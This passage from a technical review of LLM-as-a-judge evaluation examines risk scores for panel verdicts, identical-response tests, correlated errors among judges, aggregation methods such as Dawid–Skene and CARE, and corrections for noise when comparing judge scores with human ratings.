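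Sensitivity depends on the estimated effect of each condition, not directly on whether the verdict for this pair changed. In the example, swapping the order changes the probability from .79 to .43. If the preference for A were 4 instead of 0.5, the probability would change only from .99 to .96. S therefore mostly identifies pairs whose preference is weak enough for a typical swap to change the probability much.

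Each signal becomes a percentile by comparison with a separate set of unlabelled pairs. The risk score, called SCUR (Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk), combines them:

SCUR = 1 − [(1 − U)(1 − C)(1 − S)]^(1/3)

One extreme signal is enough to produce a high score. In one Chatbot Arena pair, every judge chose A but the human label was B. U and C were unremarkable, at .65 and .48, but S was almost 1, and the score was .967. This score ranks the pair's risk relative to other pairs and is not a 97% probability that the verdict was wrong.

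The method doesn't need correct answers to calculate the scores. Ba and colleagues used correct answers only afterwards, to count errors on five benchmarks. The table compares the error rate among all test pairs with the rate in the half that SCUR rated safest. The last column gives the error rate in the half rated safest by the best of four simpler measures, such as how evenly the votes split.

| Benchmark | Judges | Test pairs | Error, all pairs | Error, safest half by SCUR | Error, safest half by best simpler measure |
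|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 17 | 3,465 | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 6 | 4,000 | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 17 | 5,617 | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar (instruction following) | 5 | 83 | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| LLMEval² (preferences) | 5 | 40 | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

SCUR was best on every benchmark, but a simpler measure gave most of the same benefit. On LLMEval², half of the test set is only 20 pairs, so the one-percentage-point difference is less than one pair. HaluEval and MMLU had no swapped or reworded conditions, so SCUR used only U and C on those benchmarks.

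SCUR's advantage was clearer among pairs on which exactly the same judges had voted for each side. A measure based only on votes can't separate these pairs. SCUR gave a wrong verdict a higher score than a right one 69% of the time, compared with 62% for the best simpler measure, which used the judges' stated probabilities.

Nearly one in five of the "safest" Chatbot Arena verdicts still disagreed with the human label. Some of these disagreements may be matters of taste, but MMLU has an answer key, and the panel was wrong on 6.2% of the safest half. Ba and colleagues describe q as the panel's consensus preference, "rather than a correctness oracle". They also warn that a low score does not guarantee correctness, particularly when judges share errors. If every judge confidently prefers the wrong answer under every condition, all three signals will be low.

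### Two identical responses

If both responses are the same text, their quality difference is zero, and only the position effect and noise remain in the formula. A judge with b = 0.8 that is forced to choose would pick the first copy 69% of the time. If the judge is allowed to declare a tie, it should always do so.

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) test judges by having them compare identical responses. They call a preference between such responses "dark current", after the current that a light sensor produces in the dark. Since the content is the same, the preference must come from the position, the labels, random variation or some other part of the setup.

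A judge could pass by calling every pair a tie, so Usami and colleagues also tested whether it could choose the better of two different responses. They used 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that labels one response in each pair as better. They tested a neutral judging prompt and a stricter one that allowed a choice only if the responses differed materially in quality.

| Judge | Prompt | Preferences between identical responses | Correct choices between different responses |
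|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 of 102 | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 of 102 | 87% |

With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b chose correctly 89% of the time but was the only configuration in the table to prefer a copy. Under the strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B's ties on different responses rose from 1 to 67 out of 204, and its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong choice is than a tie. A configuration with zero failures in 102 tests could still have a true failure rate of up to 2.9%, at 95% confidence.

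Whether a judge declares a tie can also depend on the type of text. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie for all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts but chose a winner in all 80 tests with empty or whitespace-only responses. Combining these results would give a failure rate of 67% and wrongly suggest that the judge fails on ordinary text.

A judge that passes the test with duplicate responses on ordinary text may still have position effects. The same Llama model also compared 60 pairs of differently worded responses that met the same number of requirements, in both orders. It chose the same position both times in 58 pairs. A likely explanation is that the judge can recognise a duplicate and call it a tie, which it can't do when the wording differs. An analyst therefore has to swap the order of differently worded responses to measure position effects on them.

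The test also can't detect a preference for longer answers or for the judge's own output, since both copies have the same length and source. Nor does it show how well a judge handles a particular kind of task. In a larger study with 485 tasks, a Qwen3.5 model never preferred one copy over the other and passed the overall accuracy test under both prompts. But on tasks that required following precise instructions, it chose the better response only 38% of the time under the strict prompt.

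Testing a judge on different responses of equal quality is harder because someone has to establish that they are equal. Usami and colleagues did this for short computer programs by running two versions on every allowed input. Three judges called all 96 equivalent pairs ties with both prompts and in both orders. Essays and conversations can't be checked exhaustively, so a consistent preference between two apparently equal responses could reflect a bias or a real difference that the analyst missed.

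## Errors that all judges share

Most of the models so far assume conditional independence between judges: among samples of equal quality, one judge's error doesn't help to predict another's. For n judges with verdicts J₁ to Jₙ and a true label Y, the assumption is:

P(J₁, …, Jₙ | Y) = P(J₁ | Y) × … × P(Jₙ | Y)

This is the local independence assumption of item response theory, applied to judges instead of test questions. It fails when one judge repeats the same misreading across prompts, and a panel of judges restores it only if they make different mistakes. Language models probably don't, because companies train them on overlapping text and analysts usually give them the same judging prompt.

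### The limit of averaging

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, splits each judge's score into three parts:

score = quality + shared error + private noise

Averaging scores across judges shrinks only the noise, which differs from judge to judge. The average of a large panel therefore converges on quality plus the error that all the judges share, just as averaging one judge's scores across prompt variants leaves that judge's own error in place.

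The covariance between two judges' scores, which measures how far they vary together, equals the variance of quality plus the variance of the shared error, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two. Suppose the covariance is 1.5. If quality has a variance of 1.5 and there is no shared error, a large panel's average will correlate almost perfectly with quality. If quality has a variance of 0.5 and the shared error 1.0, the average will correlate with quality at only √(0.5/1.5), or about .58. When quality and all the errors are normally distributed, both cases predict the same distribution of scores, however many judges and samples there are. To tell them apart, an analyst needs evidence from outside the panel or a further assumption, such as that some judges are more prone to the shared error than others.

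### The effective number of judges

In practice, judges' errors are partly shared and partly their own. If every pair of errors has correlation r and each error has variance σ², the average error of n judges has variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. The average of m independent errors would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

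An earlier section used this formula for repeated ratings by one judge. For nine judges with r = 0.44, it gives 9/4.52, or about two.

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| .20 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| .44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

At a correlation of .44, not even a hundred judges are worth three independent ones.

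### Nine judges on four datasets

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation on four datasets for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the datasets come from ChaosNLI, which has 100 people's answers to each of its reasoning questions. In MNLI and SNLI, judges decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. In AlphaNLI, they choose between two hypotheses. The fourth dataset, RewardBench, has pairs of chatbot answers with a fixed correct choice.

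Kohli used 1,000 questions from each dataset and counted a ChaosNLI answer as wrong if it differed from the human majority. Kohli then calculated the correlation between the two judges' errors for each of the 36 pairs of judges.

| Dataset | Mean correlation | Effective judges | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | .391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
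| SNLI | .354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | .328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | .440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from simulations in which each judge kept its own error rates but erred independently. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 29 of them.

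The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because someone without the correct answers couldn't know which judge was best. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI questions, so voting was still 4.5 percentage points more accurate than picking a judge at random.

Hard questions might explain some of the correlation, since every judge is more likely to fail on them. To check, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The mean correlation on MNLI fell from .391 to .060, so difficulty for people accounts for little of it. Some questions may be hard for language models but not for people. The test can't detect these, but they would still reduce the value of a panel.

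The human majority is also a debatable standard when people are nearly evenly split, and Kohli deliberately included many such questions. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 judges on the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and the lowest figure came from RewardBench, where the correct choices are fixed.

Changing the set-up did not help. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the effective number on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.17, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Keeping only the best judge from each family did not help either, and gave 1.93. Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, were the most strongly correlated pair, at .603. Yang and colleagues also found that juries of mixed model families did worse than independent judges would.

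Newer judges show the same pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities without writing text. On all seven sets of samples with graded scores, the four judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, for example, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and labels. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the LLM verdicts matched its answer, while 50.3% would be expected if their errors were independent.

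Some of these shared "errors" may be differences in scoring convention. The human raters had each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges had rewritten rubrics. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three LLM judges scored lower on average than the human raters did.

### The Dawid–Skene model

A cleverer way of combining verdicts might seem to solve the problem. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic method for labels in 1979. It gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each possible verdict for each true label. Nobody knows the true labels, so the algorithm estimates them together with the matrices:

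1. Guess each sample's label, for example by majority vote.
2. Calculate every judge's confusion matrix as if those guesses were correct.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each label, which gives more weight to judges that seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Step 3 multiplies the judges' probabilities together, which is valid only if they err independently. Suppose five judges label answers as safe or unsafe, and both labels are equally common. Three of them always give identical verdicts and are right 70% of the time. The other two are right 80% of the time and err independently. The identical judges win every majority vote, so the algorithm estimates their accuracy at 100%. It estimates the two better judges' accuracy at 62%, which is how often they match the other three, and further rounds don't change either estimate.

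In Kohli's study, Dawid–Skene did slightly better than majority vote on AlphaNLI (89.5% against 88.7%) and worse on MNLI (70.7% against 72.0%). Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers, gained at most 0.2 points on any dataset.

Adding judges may not correct the errors of a method that assumes they are independent. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove this with a constructed case. In it, a panel splits about evenly on safe answers but votes almost as a block on unsafe ones, half the time for "safe" and half the time for "unsafe". Each judge alone is no better than chance, so multiplying the judges' separate probabilities gives no information. Yet with a large panel, a rule that flags every near-unanimous vote as unsafe would make almost no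 mistakes. In another version of the case, each judge is better than chance, but the paper proves that methods assuming independence still get a fixed share of samples wrong however many judges there are.

Their alternative models how judges' votes depend on one another, and it beat the classical methods on three real datasets. It works when the pattern of agreement differs between good and bad samples, so it cannot reveal the error if judges are just as unanimous when they are wrong as when they are right. The risk scores for panel verdicts in the previous section have the same weakness.

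### How CARE models shared errors

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to estimate the shared errors and remove them. Their model has one hidden factor for quality and others for confounders, which are features such as length or formality that affect several judges' scores without being part of quality. The method has five steps:

1. Calculate the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and invert it. In the inverse, called the precision matrix, an entry near zero means that two judges' scores are unrelated once the other judges' scores are taken into account.
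2. Split this matrix into two parts. A sparse part, with few non-zero entries, represents direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of one model. A low-rank part, built from a few simple patterns, represents hidden factors that affect many judges.
3. Extract the hidden factors. One version, CARE-SVD, takes the main patterns of the low-rank part, each of which has a loading (a weight) for every judge.
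4. Decide which factor is quality.
5. Combine the scores, using the loadings on that factor as weights.

A second version, CARE-Tensor, is for cases where quality and the confounder each have two levels, such as good or bad and long or short. In step 3, it uses the sparse part to divide the judges into three groups with no direct links between them. It then multiplies scores from the three groups together, averages the products over all samples, and finds the four sets of typical scores, one for each combination of quality and confounder, that would produce those averages. These three-way averages contain information that covariances between pairs of judges do not, unless the scores follow a normal distribution.

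CARE-SVD has been proven to recover the factors, but under demanding conditions. The factors must be independent, differ in strength, and have orthogonal or nearly orthogonal loading patterns. Two patterns are orthogonal if the products of their loadings on each judge sum to zero. If quality affects all judges equally, the pattern of a length confounder is orthogonal to quality's only if its effects on the judges sum to zero, which requires some judges to reward length and others to penalise it. If every judge rewards length to the same extent, length and quality have the same pattern and CARE-SVD merges them into one factor. CARE-SVD therefore can't remove a bias that all judges share equally, though it can remove one that varies among them.

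### What CARE gained

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 human-labelled datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average absolute error on the six datasets with numerical scores. They compared CARE with majority vote, a plain average and two statistical methods that ignore confounders.

| Dataset | Plain average | Best alternative | CARE-SVD | Reduction from best alternative |
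|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET (simplified sentences, 0–100) | 33.66 | 29.07 | 27.63 | 5% |
| FeedbackQA (answers) | 0.830 | 0.793 | 0.730 | 8% |
| Review-5K (research papers) | 2.274 | 2.274 | 1.957 | 14% |
| Summarize from Feedback | 1.394 | 1.362 | 1.325 | 3% |
| UltraFeedback (chatbot answers) | 0.686 | 0.680 | 0.623 | 8% |
| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 1.037 | 0.923 | 0.694 | 25% |

The paper's headline error reduction of up to 26.8% is for CARE relative to majority vote on UltraFeedback. Majority vote is a poor way to combine numerical scores, and CARE reduced error by 9% relative to a plain average.

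CARE-Tensor beat every alternative on five of the six datasets with labels or preferences. Its largest gain was on pairs of summaries, where its accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 71.8% for the best alternative. CARE-SVD did worse than a plain average on three of the six. On SHP, a set of human preferences between responses, it got 54.3% right, compared with 63.4% for the plain average.

Zhao and colleagues describe the method as working without ground-truth labels, but they chose its settings by measuring performance on a validation set of 15% of the data. This presumably required the human labels, which a plain average doesn't use, so some of the gain may come from this tuning.

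### Which factor is quality?

By default, CARE-SVD treats the factor that explains the most shared variation as quality. Zhao and colleagues checked this rule by trying each factor on the six scoring datasets, and the leading factor always came closest to the human scores. The check required human scores, so a user without them would have to assume that the rule holds for new data.

The rule can fail. In a simulation where most of the judges' features depended only on a confounder, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance as the confounder grew stronger. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but it was given the correct grouping of judges and labelled samples to identify the quality factor.

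Another option is to choose the factor with the most even loadings, on the theory that quality affects all competent judges while a bias affects only a few. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a panel of ten language models, two human raters, and two simple programs that scored answers by length or keywords. One factor had a loading of 0.74 for one of the programs and near zero for most other judges, so it was clearly a confounder. But a bias common to all the judges would also have even loadings, so it would be mistaken for quality.

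The same experiment leaves some doubt about whether the factor labelled quality measures only quality. Its loadings were 0.80 for Mistral 7B and 0.72 for Phi-4-mini, but only 0.34 for each of the two human raters. The human ratings may be noisier, or the factor may partly measure something the language models share with each other but not with people.

A user can also correlate each factor with measurable features of the text, such as length. On Review-5K, one confounder correlated with length at about .49. This check can expose only the biases that someone thinks to measure. A correlation between length and the main factor would also be ambiguous, because better answers may be longer.

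### Length and self-description in 25 models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) offers evidence that LLM judges may share a tendency to mistake length for verbosity. The study collected 2,500 responses from 25 models. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated them on five traits, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The study defined verbosity as unrequested material, such as disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help, rather than length. Across the 25 models, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with average word count at .87, compared with .44 for the human ratings.

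The judges probably rely on length, but these figures exaggerate the contrast with people. Contreras estimated the reliability of each model's average human verbosity rating at only .31. Noise of that size would reduce a true correlation of .79 to the observed .44 (.79 × √.31), leaving only a small gap between people and judges. The reliability estimate is rough, so the size of the real difference is uncertain.

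The other finding is harder to explain by noise. Each model also answered a questionnaire about its own behaviour. For responsiveness, which means adapting to and engaging with users, these self-descriptions correlated with the judges' ratings at .53 but with human ratings at only .18. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation with human ratings to .26. Differences in length, formatting and exclamation marks did not account for the judges' agreement with the self-descriptions. One possible explanation is that training gives language models a common idea of what a helpful assistant is like, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they rate others.

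The evidence is suggestive at best. The difference between .53 and .18 has a p-value of .042 without correction for multiple tests, and none of the other four traits showed a clear link between self-descriptions and judges' ratings. With only 25 models, Contreras could not rule out that a single common factor explains all three sets of ratings. Still, a researcher who validated the questionnaire only against LLM judges would have thought it much more accurate than the human ratings suggest.

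### When the outside evidence shares the error

Human ratings can help separate quality from the judges' shared error, which judge scores alone can't do, but only if people don't make the same error. Suppose quality has a variance of 1.0 and the shared error has a variance of 0.5, so that two judges' scores have a covariance of 1.5. If people's errors are unrelated to the judges', the covariance between a judge's scores and a human rater's is 1.0, and subtracting it from 1.5 gives the correct variance for the shared error. If people make the same error at half the strength, that covariance is 1.25, and the analyst will estimate the shared error's variance at only 0.25. If they make it at full strength, the estimate is zero, and the analyst will count all of the shared error as quality.

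Sunkavalli derives a way to estimate this contamination from at least two judges and two sets of reference ratings, without assuming that either set is clean. In a simulation, one set's errors had a true correlation of .50 with the judges' shared error. The usual method, which treats the other set as clean, estimated that correlation at .50 when the other set was clean, but at about zero when the other set's errors had a correlation of .6 with the shared error. Sunkavalli's estimator gave .50 throughout.

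However, the estimator assumes that all judges respond equally to quality and to the shared error. Sunkavalli tested two real panels, one of three people rating stories and one of six language models from different providers, and both failed a check of this assumption. If the judges and the reference ratings all use ordered categories, such as scores from 1 to 5, the method cannot determine the contamination at all without further assumptions, however many sets of reference ratings the analyst collects.

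## Comparing estimated quality with human ratings

Human ratings are the main evidence on whether θ measures the intended quality, even if people share some of the judges' errors. The simplest comparison is a correlation between judge and human scores. Choi and colleagues wanted to know how the scores differ as well as how much, so they added two measures based on θ. They designed these measures for judges that had passed their prompt-consistency tests but report results for all 140 combinations of judge and criterion, most of which had failed those tests.

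### The θ ratio and the Wasserstein distance

The θ ratio compares how far apart the judge and the human raters place their best and worst samples:

θ range = median θ of samples with the highest score − median θ of samples with the lowest score

θ ratio = judge's θ range / human θ range

For example, if a judge's 5s have a median θ of 1.5 and its 1s have a median of −1.5, its range is 3. If the human range is 2, the ratio is 1.5. Choi and colleagues interpret a ratio above 1 as a sign that the judge exaggerates differences in quality, and a ratio below 1 as a sign that it misses differences people would notice. Their ICML slides define the ratio by the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) but print the same results.

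The Wasserstein distance, D_W, compares the whole distributions of judge and human θ values. When the two sets are the same size, the analyst sorts each from lowest to highest and averages the absolute differences between values of the same rank. If every judge value is 0.3 above the human value of the same rank, the distance is 0.3. Choi and colleagues chose this measure because correlation does not reflect the location or shape of a distribution.

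| Benchmark | θ ratio | Wasserstein distance | Correlation of scores with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.96 to 2.29 | 0.21 to 0.57 | .40 to .75 |
| TopicalChat (chat replies) | 1.71 to 3.19 | 0.31 to 0.57 | .21 to .54 |
| HelpSteer-2 (answers) | 0.99 to 1.86 | 0.15 to 0.53 | −.03 to .49 |
| VIEScore (images) | 0.86 to 4.40 | 0.33 to 0.61 | −.25 to .22 |

Only four of the 140 ratios were below 1. The highest, 4.40, was for GPT-4o's ratings of how natural and defect-free the edited images looked. Most correlations on the text tasks were between .2 and .5, and those on the images were close to zero.

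### Why the ratio is usually above 1

A ratio above 1 can mean that the judge exaggerates, but it can also arise when the judge uses the extreme scores less often than people do. Suppose a judge and a group of people agree perfectly about quality, so each sample has the same θ for both, and θ follows a standard normal distribution. The people give the lowest score to the worst 20% of samples and the highest to the best 20%, so the median θ is −1.28 for the lowest score and 1.28 for the highest. The judge gives these scores only to the worst 2% and the best 2%, so its medians are −2.33 and 2.33, and the ratio is 1.8.

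Precision also affects the comparison, because the prior pulls less precise estimates more strongly toward zero. If the judge's estimates have a reliability of .9 and the human estimates .5, their standard deviations will be about 0.95 and 0.71. This alone would give a ratio of 1.3, and a Wasserstein distance of about 0.19 if both distributions are normal. Judges that answer four near-identical prompts will usually have the higher estimated reliability, so we would expect many ratios above 1 even if judge and human ratings reflected the same differences in quality.

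### A reversed judge can score perfectly

The Wasserstein distance doesn't depend on which sample has which θ. In this example, the judge's order is the exact reverse of the human one:

| Sample | Human θ | Judge θ |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 1.5 | −1.5 |

After sorting, both columns are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the distance is 0. If each side gives its highest score to its top sample and its lowest to its bottom sample, the θ ratio is 1. Both measures indicate perfect alignment, but the correlation is −1. A judge that assigned the same four values at random would also have a distance of 0.

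In a milder case from the published results, Llama 4 Scout's ratings of image quality on one task had a distance of 0.33, even though their correlation with human ratings was −.02. Qwen3-235B's ratings of factual consistency in summaries had a larger distance, 0.42, but a correlation of .73.

The distance may also fail to detect leniency, although Choi and colleagues take a large distance with a ratio near 1 to mean that a judge is "systematically more lenient or strict" than people. They fit each judge with a prior that centres θ on zero, and they don't describe how they fitted the human ratings. If they fitted those separately with the same prior, uniform leniency would move only the thresholds, like the gap between judges A and B earlier, and the distance would be 0.

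Their other results suggest that this happened. GPT-4o-mini's verbosity ratings on HelpSteer-2 had a distance of 0.17, the fourth lowest in the study. These ratings had a correlation of .40 with human ratings, but Krippendorff's alpha, which counts a constant gap as disagreement, was −0.28. If alpha used squared differences, the correlation can be positive while alpha is negative only if the average scores differ. If the spreads were also equal, the averages would be nearly two standard deviations apart. An analyst can detect such a gap by comparing the raw averages or by putting people and judges on one scale, as in the human-anchored Rasch model described earlier.

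### A different scale or a different construct

Choi and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a judge's scores may not match human ratings: a "calibration mismatch", where the judge measures the same quality on a different scale, and a "validity gap", where it measures something else. To tell them apart, they plotted the judge's median θ for each human score. On the coherence of summaries, the median rose with the human score for all seven judges, though at different rates. On the quality of edited images, the median sometimes levelled off or fell as the human score rose. They conclude that rescaling the judges' scores could correct some of the mismatch on text but would not help with images.

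The distinction is useful, but the text results don't fall clearly on one side of it. At a correlation of .5, a straight line fitted to the judge's scores accounts for only a quarter of the variance in human ratings. Rescaling the scores can't recover the rest, because it leaves the correlation unchanged. A positive relationship is enough to make the median rise, even if the judge and the human raters disagree widely about individual samples. Some of that disagreement may come from errors in the human ratings, so the correlation is a poor measure of the judge until it is corrected for them.

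### Correcting for noise in the human ratings

Random errors in either set of ratings lower the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge reliability × human reliability)

The errors add to the variance of each set but not, if they are independent, to the covariance between the sets. Charles Spearman's correction, published in 1904, rearranges the formula:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(judge reliability × human reliability)

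Correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of .40 to .60 when the judge's reliability is .9 and the human ratings' reliability is .5. According to *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026), the correction assumes that the errors average zero for every sample, that the errors in the two sets of measurements are independent, and that no repetition of the measurement shifts all the samples together.

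The human reliability must be that of the ratings in the comparison. If the analyst averages n ratings for each sample, and a single rating has reliability r₁, the reliability of the average is:

reliability of the average = n r₁ / (1 + (n − 1) r₁)

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares a model's estimates of how safe streets look with people's ratings of the images. A single human rating had a reliability of only .138, so the expected correlation for even a perfect model would be just .37 with one rating per image, .78 with ten and .87 with twenty. The images had 7.4 ratings on average, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the model's correlation from .26 to about .36. Most of the gap between the model and people was therefore not due to noise in the ratings.

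A perfect judge's correlation with human ratings can be no higher than the square root of the ratings' reliability. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates this ceiling for data in which some samples have noisier ratings than others. The ceiling can be much higher than the correlation a single human rater reaches. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), the average fluency mark from 80 trained raters had a reliability of .979, so the ceiling was .99, but one trained rater's marks had a correlation of .62 with that average. A judge with a correlation of .70 would be well below the ceiling but closer to the average than a typical human rater.

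### When the correction fails

The correction becomes unstable when reliability is low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges against ratings by workers, estimated the reliability of the average human rating for each occupation at .093, which gives a ceiling of about .30. The paper calls this "assumption-dependent context, not a universal ceiling". The reliability estimate came from splitting the raters into two halves and correlating their averages. The interval for that correlation ran from .010 to .087, which corresponds to ceilings from .14 to .40. Dividing an observed correlation of .20 by the higher ceiling gives .50, while dividing it by the lower one gives 1.4, which is impossible for a correlation.

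Li and Ni found the same problem when they correlated two measures of how hard images are for a neural network to classify. The standard correction gave values above 1 or below −1 in 70 of 100 image classes, and the most extreme was about 24,000. They prove that the correction can have an infinite expected squared error even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate data. Their alternative corrects only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and it divides by the upper ends of their confidence intervals instead of the estimates. In a simulation with 500 units, its squared error was less than half that of the uncorrected correlation.

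Errors that people and judges share raise the observed correlation. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and the judge's scores and the human ratings both contain the same error, with a variance of 0.5. Each also has independent noise with a variance of 0.5. The observed correlation is 1.5/2 = .75. Each set of ratings also has a reliability of .75, because the shared error is stable and counts as signal. Correcting for unreliability therefore gives a correlation of 1, although even without noise the judge's scores would correlate with actual quality at only .82.

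Noise is unlikely to explain the image judges' low correlation with human ratings in Choi and colleagues' study. Even if the judge's scores were noise-free, the human ratings would need a reliability of about .01 for a true correlation of .50 to appear as .05. An observed correlation of .40 is harder to interpret. Corrected for unreliability in the human ratings, it becomes .57 if their reliability is .5 and .42 if it is .9, so the text results could reflect anything from moderate to fairly good agreement about quality.

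### Eight human raters and 17 judges

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues had enough human ratings to estimate this noise. They used 1,600 SummEval summaries, written by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated the summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency (whether the facts in the summary match the article), fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues had 17 open-weight models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rate the same summaries on the same criteria.

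They fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the judges' ratings, each with a single latent quality, θ, per summary across all four criteria. Comparing θ between the models can show whether the judges and people put the summaries in a similar order, but not whether the judges as a group were more lenient, because both models centre quality and severity on zero.

The two sets of quality estimates correlated at .37. Their reliabilities were .859 for people and .948 for judges, so Spearman's correction raises the correlation only to .41. Taken at face value, this would mean the judges disagreed with people about quality for reasons other than noise.

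Changing the human panel gave a very different answer:

| Human panel | Judges | Rank correlation of quality | Rank correlation of residual hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight raters | All 17 | .371 | .089 |
| All eight raters | Seven with at least 7 billion parameters | .408 | .039 |
| Three experts | Seven with at least 7 billion parameters | .688 | .092 |

Removing the smaller judges made little difference, but then removing the crowd workers raised the correlation between estimated quality and human ratings from .41 to .69. This problem was not apparent from the human reliability of .859. The crowd workers may have consistently valued something different from the experts. Alternatively, each worker may have let one overall impression affect all four scores, so that errors repeated across criteria looked like a reliable signal. Either way, the correlation for the full panel was low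 partly because of whose ratings Cong and colleagues used as the standard.

### Which summaries are hard to score

The table's last column concerns a different question. Two groups could agree on which summaries are good and still have trouble with different ones. For each summary and criterion, Cong and colleagues calculated residual hardness, the average distance between the scores and the model's predictions:

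residual hardness = mean of |observed score − expected score| over the raters in a group

If three raters have expected scores of 3.2, 3.8 and 4.1 but give 2, 5 and 4, the distances are 1.2, 1.2 and 0.1, and the hardness is their mean, 0.83. The expected scores already account for each rater's severity, so a predictably low score from a strict rater doesn't increase the hardness.

Hardness estimates from human and judge ratings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of .089 over the 6,400 summary-criterion pairs. The correlation was similar when Cong and colleagues left out poorly fitting raters (.073) or fitted human and judge ratings in one model (.104).

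Noise may partly explain the low correlation. For the expert panel, each hardness value is an average of just three distances, and Cong and colleagues don't estimate its reliability. If the reliabilities were .3 for people and .6 for judges, a true correlation of .50 would appear as .21. The low correlation is therefore weaker evidence of different patterns of difficulty than it seems.

The differences between criteria are more convincing because they average over 1,600 summaries. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if its hardness was above the group's overall median.

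| Criterion | Hard for judges | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 35% | 57% |
| Fluency | 49% | 49% |
| Relevance | 42% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 51% |

The gap for consistency grew from 24 to 26 percentage points when the comparison included only experts and the larger judges. Cong and colleagues suggest that judges struggle to check a summary's facts against the article, while people apply more varied standards to coherence.

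These percentages are relative, because about half of each group's cases are hard by definition. If consistency is unusually hard for the judges, some other criterion must look easier. The table therefore doesn't show that people find coherence harder than judges do in absolute terms.

High hardness doesn't always mean that raters were unsure, either. Suppose a summary is fluent, coherent and relevant but contains an invented fact, and every judge gives it a 1 for consistency and a 5 for everything else. The model assigns one quality to the whole summary, so it might predict a 4 for consistency. The hardness would then be 3, although the judges agreed and were right. Cong and colleagues found that hardness had a rank correlation of −.83 to −.87 with a weighted measure of local agreement among people, but only −.37 to −.62 among judges. Much of the judges' hardness may therefore reflect scores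 that they agreed on but the model could not predict. Giving each summary a separate quality for each criterion would test this.

Cong and colleagues also tried to predict which cases would be easy for people but hard for judges, about 23% of the total, so that a person could review them. A classifier that used the wording and length of the summary and article ranked such a case above one of the others 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is probably too weak to decide which summaries need human review. Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, offer another way to find doubtful scores on SummEval. They give each summary a set of plausible scores that contains the reference score at a guaranteed rate, and treat a wide set as a sign that the judge's score may be unreliable.

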